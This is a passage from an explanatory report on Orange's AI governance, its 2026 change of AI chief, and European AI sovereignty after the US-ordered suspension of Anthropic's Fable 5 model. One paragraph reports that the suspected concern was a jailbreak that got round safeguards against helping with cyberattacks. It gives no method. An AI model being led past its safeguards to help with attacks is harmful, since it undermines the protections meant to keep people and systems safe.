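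The council's work on image recognition is the closest to a documented case. Orange Business sells software that interprets camera images, and the council studied seven uses of it. The ethical questions vary widely by use, since counting people in a queue is much less intrusive than following a particular person through a shop. Adle-Aiguier did not say which seven uses the council examined or whether it asked for changes. She said the council's recommendations and validation were a commercial advantage and a "guarantee of quality".

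In 2020 an outside auditor, the certification company Bureau Veritas, examined what Orange was doing to promote diversity and avoid discrimination in AI, according to Orange. Orange passed and became the first company to receive the GEEIS-AI label. The audit came two years before the Charter and did not cover energy use, security or the accuracy of answers. Orange renewed the label in early 2025, when it was extended to generative AI.

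The label is also not fully independent of Orange. The Arborus fund, which promotes equality at work, created the label and chose Bureau Veritas to do the audits, according to Arborus' *Orange 1st company to obtain the GEEIS-AI label*. Orange is a founding member of the fund, as Arborus and Orange (2025) acknowledge in their joint charter on inclusive AI. Bureau Veritas may still have done the audits rigorously.

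Orange could make its 100% claim easier to check without revealing secrets. Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who directs its research on ethical AI, said in 2025 that the company tracks how many AI systems it has and how many projects its units have analysed for ethics. If Orange published both numbers for new projects, outsiders could see what share had been reviewed. The number of projects it changed or stopped would be even more useful, since a review that never stops a project may not be very demanding.

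In Orange's *2025 Yearbook*, Jacques Aschenbroich, the outgoing chairman, wrote that the board had overseen the introduction of AI within a "robust governance framework", but he gave no results from that oversight. The GSMA's model for operators treats internal and external audits as the last line of defence, and Orange's public evidence is weakest on external audits.

Patrick Donegan, an analyst at the research firm HardenStance, raised a different objection in Light Reading soon after Orange created the council. He welcomed the council but argued that ethics rules assume the designers stay in control of the system, and that an attacker who reprogrammed it would undo their work. He suggested that Orange join a European standards group on AI security, to which its rivals Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom already belonged.

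The Charter partly met this objection in 2022 by including resilience and security. Orange Business has also tried to stop its programmers from using outside AI tools for coding and has told them to use Live Intelligence instead. Alvarez said one reason was to avoid leaking intellectual property. That is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it doesn't address the takeover that worried Donegan.

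Sirvent-Hien defended Orange's approach partly on commercial grounds. She said that if Orange neglected AI ethics, it could lose business, the trust of its employees and future recruits. Those risks give the company a reason to take the subject seriously, but also to keep embarrassing findings private.

### What the executives said about the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide or use AI, with stricter rules for riskier systems. It took effect on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages.

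In January 2024, before the law was final, Jarrett said he was pleased to see the EU in particular tackling the subject "in a cooperative and open way". He was also "very optimistic" because the industry had mobilised so quickly. He praised the process but did not endorse any particular rule.

Zerbib sounded more impatient about a year later. He asked EU countries to apply the rules on data and AI in the same way, so that companies working in several of them would not face extra difficulties. He wrote that boosting innovation had become urgent as the Act entered its implementation phase. His position is compatible with Jarrett's, since a company can support a law and still want it to be easy to comply with.

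The company is more enthusiastic about regulation in its documents. Orange Business joined the EU's AI Pact, in which companies volunteer to start applying the AI Act's principles early. It expects stricter rules to follow and describes them as "a real business opportunity, not a hurdle". It sells help with compliance, so it stands to gain from such rules.

Orange says that it "didn't wait for legislation to take action", and the council and the Charter did both come before the Act. But Orange also had a good idea of what was coming. It had taken part in the European Commission's expert group on AI and contributed to the Commission's white paper, which Adle-Aiguier said helped it anticipate the law. She added that one purpose of the council was to prepare Orange's businesses for it.

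In early 2025 Adle-Aiguier said that Orange had a head start, with ethics officers and risk management systems already in place. The company still had to train its teams and work out with each business how the Act would affect it.

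## Why did the leadership change in 2026, and what do Javaid and Heydemann say?

Orange needed a new Chief AI Officer because Jarrett took a job at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Orange named Javaid as his successor on 24 June 2026. TelecomTV's *Orange appoints new chief AI officer* reported the same day that Jarrett was leaving for another company, which he had not yet named. The next day, he announced on LinkedIn that it was Anthropic. He planned to start in Paris on 25 August, and Javaid took over on 1 September. Unless someone stood in, Orange had no Chief AI Officer for at least a week.

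Jarrett's first task would be to help Anthropic "better understand and adapt" its products to European and African needs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic hires Orange's AI chief amid Europe push*. The task suits him because he spent seven years at Orange, which has customers on both continents. He did not disclose his title, and neither he nor Anthropic seems to have done so since. He doesn't seem to have spoken publicly about the new job beyond that LinkedIn post.

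Press reports of Jarrett's announcement give no reason for his leaving Orange, but journalists have made plausible guesses about why Anthropic hired him. The Next Web's *Anthropic hires Orange’s AI chief as its European build-out accelerates* (2026) argued that large operators are among the customers Anthropic most wants, and that Jarrett knows how they think. FW.MEDIA suggested that Anthropic wanted someone who had introduced AI across a very large and heavily regulated company.

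In a speech about a week before his announcement, Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, used an Anthropic model as her main example of Europe's dependence on American AI. Nothing on record connects the speech with his departure.

Another appointment that year was more relevant to the subject of her speech. On 1 February 2026 Guillaume Poupard, who ran the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI from 2014 to 2022, became Orange's first Group Chief Trust Officer. He defines and carries out Orange's strategy on trust and sovereignty across its networks, cloud, cybersecurity and AI, according to Business Chief's *Orange Appoints Chief Trust Officer Amid Global Tension*. This includes sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, computers and models stay under the control of the country or company that relies on them. Poupard reports to Heydemann, while the Chief AI Officer reports to Zerbib.

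### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the order.

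Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept working.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem small, said it had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

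The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate with it on protocols for future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the option to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment" for AI companies.

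### Heydemann's argument

Heydemann gave her speech around 17 June, while both models were still off. The online recording does not name the event, but it was probably VivaTech, the technology fair that opened in Paris on 17 June, where Orange was presenting its "Trust the future" strategy. She ended the speech with that phrase.

Heydemann began with the suspension, which she said applied to "non-US people and companies". The order was aimed at roughly that group, but American customers lost access as well. This didn't change the effect on European companies, and her first premise, that another country can withdraw access to a foreign model, is true. Lutnick's letter shows that it could happen again.

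Her second premise was that a company is exposed if it builds on tools it cannot "fully access, explain, govern, secure, or economically control". The degree of exposure depends on how it uses the model. A company that summarised emails with Fable 5 could have moved to another Claude model the same afternoon. A security team has more to lose, because the strongest models can find chains of software weaknesses that weaker ones miss. Heydemann considered losing control most serious in cybersecurity.

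Heydemann concluded that Europe needs to control its infrastructure, the AI models and the rights to use them. She called for Europe to stay open "but without naivety", and didn't want it to slow down or shut out foreign technology.

This conclusion doesn't fully follow. A company that can quickly switch to another good model has much of the protection it needs, even if neither it nor Europe controls a leading one. If Europe does need its own models, Heydemann announced no model, budget or deadline for providing them. Electron Libre's *Fable 5* similarly complained about European policy in general, saying that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks technological results.

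Orange also sells much of what she recommended, including networks, cloud services and cybersecurity. In an earlier speech, reported in Tomás's *Orange CEO*, she had argued that operators should be "leaders in trusted technology", so the suspension gave her a strong new example for a position she already held. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, also called the suspension a wake-up call for Europe, about two days before Heydemann used the same expression.

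She also included two other risks under the idea of control. One was cost, since a successful AI tool can be used so much that "the bill grows faster than the value created". The other was that employees might lose the ability to work without AI. She said a company that can no longer write, analyse or decide without it is "a vulnerable one". That warning applies to Orange, which has encouraged its whole staff to use Live Intelligence. Orange could test its own dependence by switching the tool off in one department for a day and seeing which work stops.

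### What European hosting and several suppliers protect

Orange depends heavily on American companies. Besides using OpenAI's models, it has built a digital copy of its network with Amazon and moved a very large amount of data to Google Cloud, according to FW.MEDIA's account of Jarrett's LinkedIn post. Even the sovereign AI that Orange Business sells uses Nvidia chips and software, as Orange Business announced when it became an Nvidia cloud partner.

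Some of these dependencies are more dangerous than others. If Nvidia stopped selling to Orange, the chips already in its data centres would keep running, though Orange would struggle to add more or replace them. But a model that Orange reaches over the internet can become unavailable within hours, as Fable 5 did.

Hosting in Europe mainly protects data. If customer records stay on a computer in France, European privacy law applies to them and fewer outsiders handle them. Business Chief describes data in a sovereign cloud as "immune from foreign laws", but whether that is true depends on who runs the cloud. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even when those companies store it abroad. A French operator running its own data centre therefore offers better protection than an American company's data centre in France, although American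 authorities may still be able to demand data from a French company that does business in the US.

European hosting does much less to guarantee access to a model. Under their 2024 agreement, OpenAI processes Orange's data in European data centres, but it still runs the models and has to obey US orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the order on Fable 5 depended on the user's nationality. A French employee would therefore have lost access even if the model had been running in Paris.

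Open-weight models are the main exception. Once Orange is running one on its own machines, the developer cannot switch it off remotely. This is true even of the American gpt-oss models that Orange began using in 2025. Orange could still lose access to later versions, so its copy would slowly fall behind. It would also have to do the maintenance and security work itself.

Using several suppliers helps most when their risks are unrelated. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in 8,000. If the only risk is a government order that would cover all three, the chance is still one in 20. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all subject to the US government, so adding a third American supplier does little to reduce the risk Heydemann described, while adding Mistral,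 which is French, reduces it much more.

A customer also has to be able to switch models in practice. Instructions written for one model can give worse results with another, and Orange's staff have made thousands of assistants that would need retesting. Orange could reduce the disruption by regularly testing its most important assistants on a second model, preferably one from outside the United States.

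### The Orange Business platform

In April 2026, two months before the suspension, Orange Business's AI chief, Alvarez, described the company's practical answer, which is the version of Live Intelligence that Orange Business sells. According to Blackman, the platform has a simple interface and can run on several kinds of cloud. Between the interface and the cloud, retrieval software finds relevant company documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Other software lets agents use the customer's business systems.

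Users can switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral by pressing a button. Orange hosts the platform in its private cloud in Grenoble, and customers can also run open models on their own premises. The software for building agents comes from LangChain, an American company, but it is open source, so Orange could keep using and changing its copy if LangChain stopped supplying it.

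Alvarez told TelecomTV that customers could use the public cloud for ordinary work and a private, trusted cloud for very sensitive data, on the same platform. He didn't want them to face an "either or choice" between Orange and the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google.

This is a sensible design, and it would have reduced the impact of losing Fable 5. But the platform's sovereignty depends on which model a customer selects. Mistral or an open model in Grenoble gives the customer considerable control. A customer who chooses Claude still depends on Anthropic and the US government, even though the interface and the documents are in France.

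Alvarez and Heydemann also differ on how much control independence requires. Heydemann said it rests "above all" on control of the models themselves. Alvarez told Blackman that Orange's job "is not to be the frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. The two positions are compatible if other Europeans build those models and Orange distributes them, which is partly the purpose of its partnership with Mistral. Customers who want the strongest AI will have to depend to some extent on American models until European ones match them.

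The two executives agree on cost. Alvarez worried about what would happen if running AI models became 10 or 100 times more expensive. The agent management tools that Orange Business launched in March include cost controls, according to RCR Wireless' *Orange Business boosts AI portfolio with new launches*. Alvarez also expected medium-sized open-weight models to need less computing power over time, which would let Orange run more AI on its own sites in more than 20 countries. He did not expect this to matter to the business in 2026 or 2027.

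Alvarez counted more than 50,000 active users outside Orange, which is a real business but a small one compared with the American platforms. Hammond and Small (2026), in *Orange Business Insights 2026*, judged that Orange had built strong platforms and now faced "the challenge of scaling them". They noted that Orange planned to rely more on other companies to sell the platforms, beginning with a deal with Tech Mahindra in March.

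### Usman Javaid

Javaid had been chief product and marketing officer of Orange Business since April 2023, responsible for its products and its own data and AI transformation, according to Orange. Orange Business launched Live Intelligence during that time.

He started his career in 2005 as a researcher at France Télécom, which later became Orange, and completed a doctorate on mobile technology and connected devices at the University of Bordeaux in 2008. He then spent 11 years at Vodafone, first on consumer products, including the launch of 4G in Europe, and later on cloud and other services for businesses. In 2019 he moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division and one of the American suppliers that Orange now wants to be able to do without. His jobs there included running cloud services across Europe, Africa and the Middle East.

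Javaid inherits Jarrett's team of researchers and software engineers. Orange has asked him to speed up and expand its AI work, and to put AI and agents "at the heart" of its networks, customer relations, operations and business services. The target of 600 million euros in value by 2028 has not changed.

Javaid talks about AI in more sweeping terms than Jarrett, his predecessor. In the LinkedIn post that TelecomTV reported in June, he called AI "a new paradigm" and wrote that approaches that had worked in the past would not be enough in future. Jarrett tended to play the technology down, telling TelcoTitans in 2026 that "there's no magic, it's just doing our job". He had also advised against using machine learning where a problem didn't need it. Javaid says he wants to embed AI in "everything we do", which seems to conflict with that advice if he means it literally. But people usually sound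 ambitious when they announce a new job, and he may well follow the advice in practice.

Javaid also wrote that AI "should make us more human, not less", and that its greatest promise was to empower people rather than replace them. Heydemann had similarly argued that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines produce more. Jarrett was more specific, wanting people to review important AI suggestions and stay involved in decisions. Whether a company supervises its AI agents is separate from whether it cuts jobs, and Javaid's post made no commitment on either.

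Javaid does not seem to have given any widely reported talk since taking over in September. The obvious occasion was Orange OpenTech, the company's innovation event near Paris from 17 to 19 November, where AI agents were a main theme. Orange's announcement does not mention him, but it quotes Zerbib, who said agents would need "verifiable identities, explicit permissions, protected data and human oversight". Zerbib's list is close to what Jarrett had asked for, and Javaid reports to Zerbib, so it is the best available guide to how Orange intends to supervise agents under its new Chief AI Officer.
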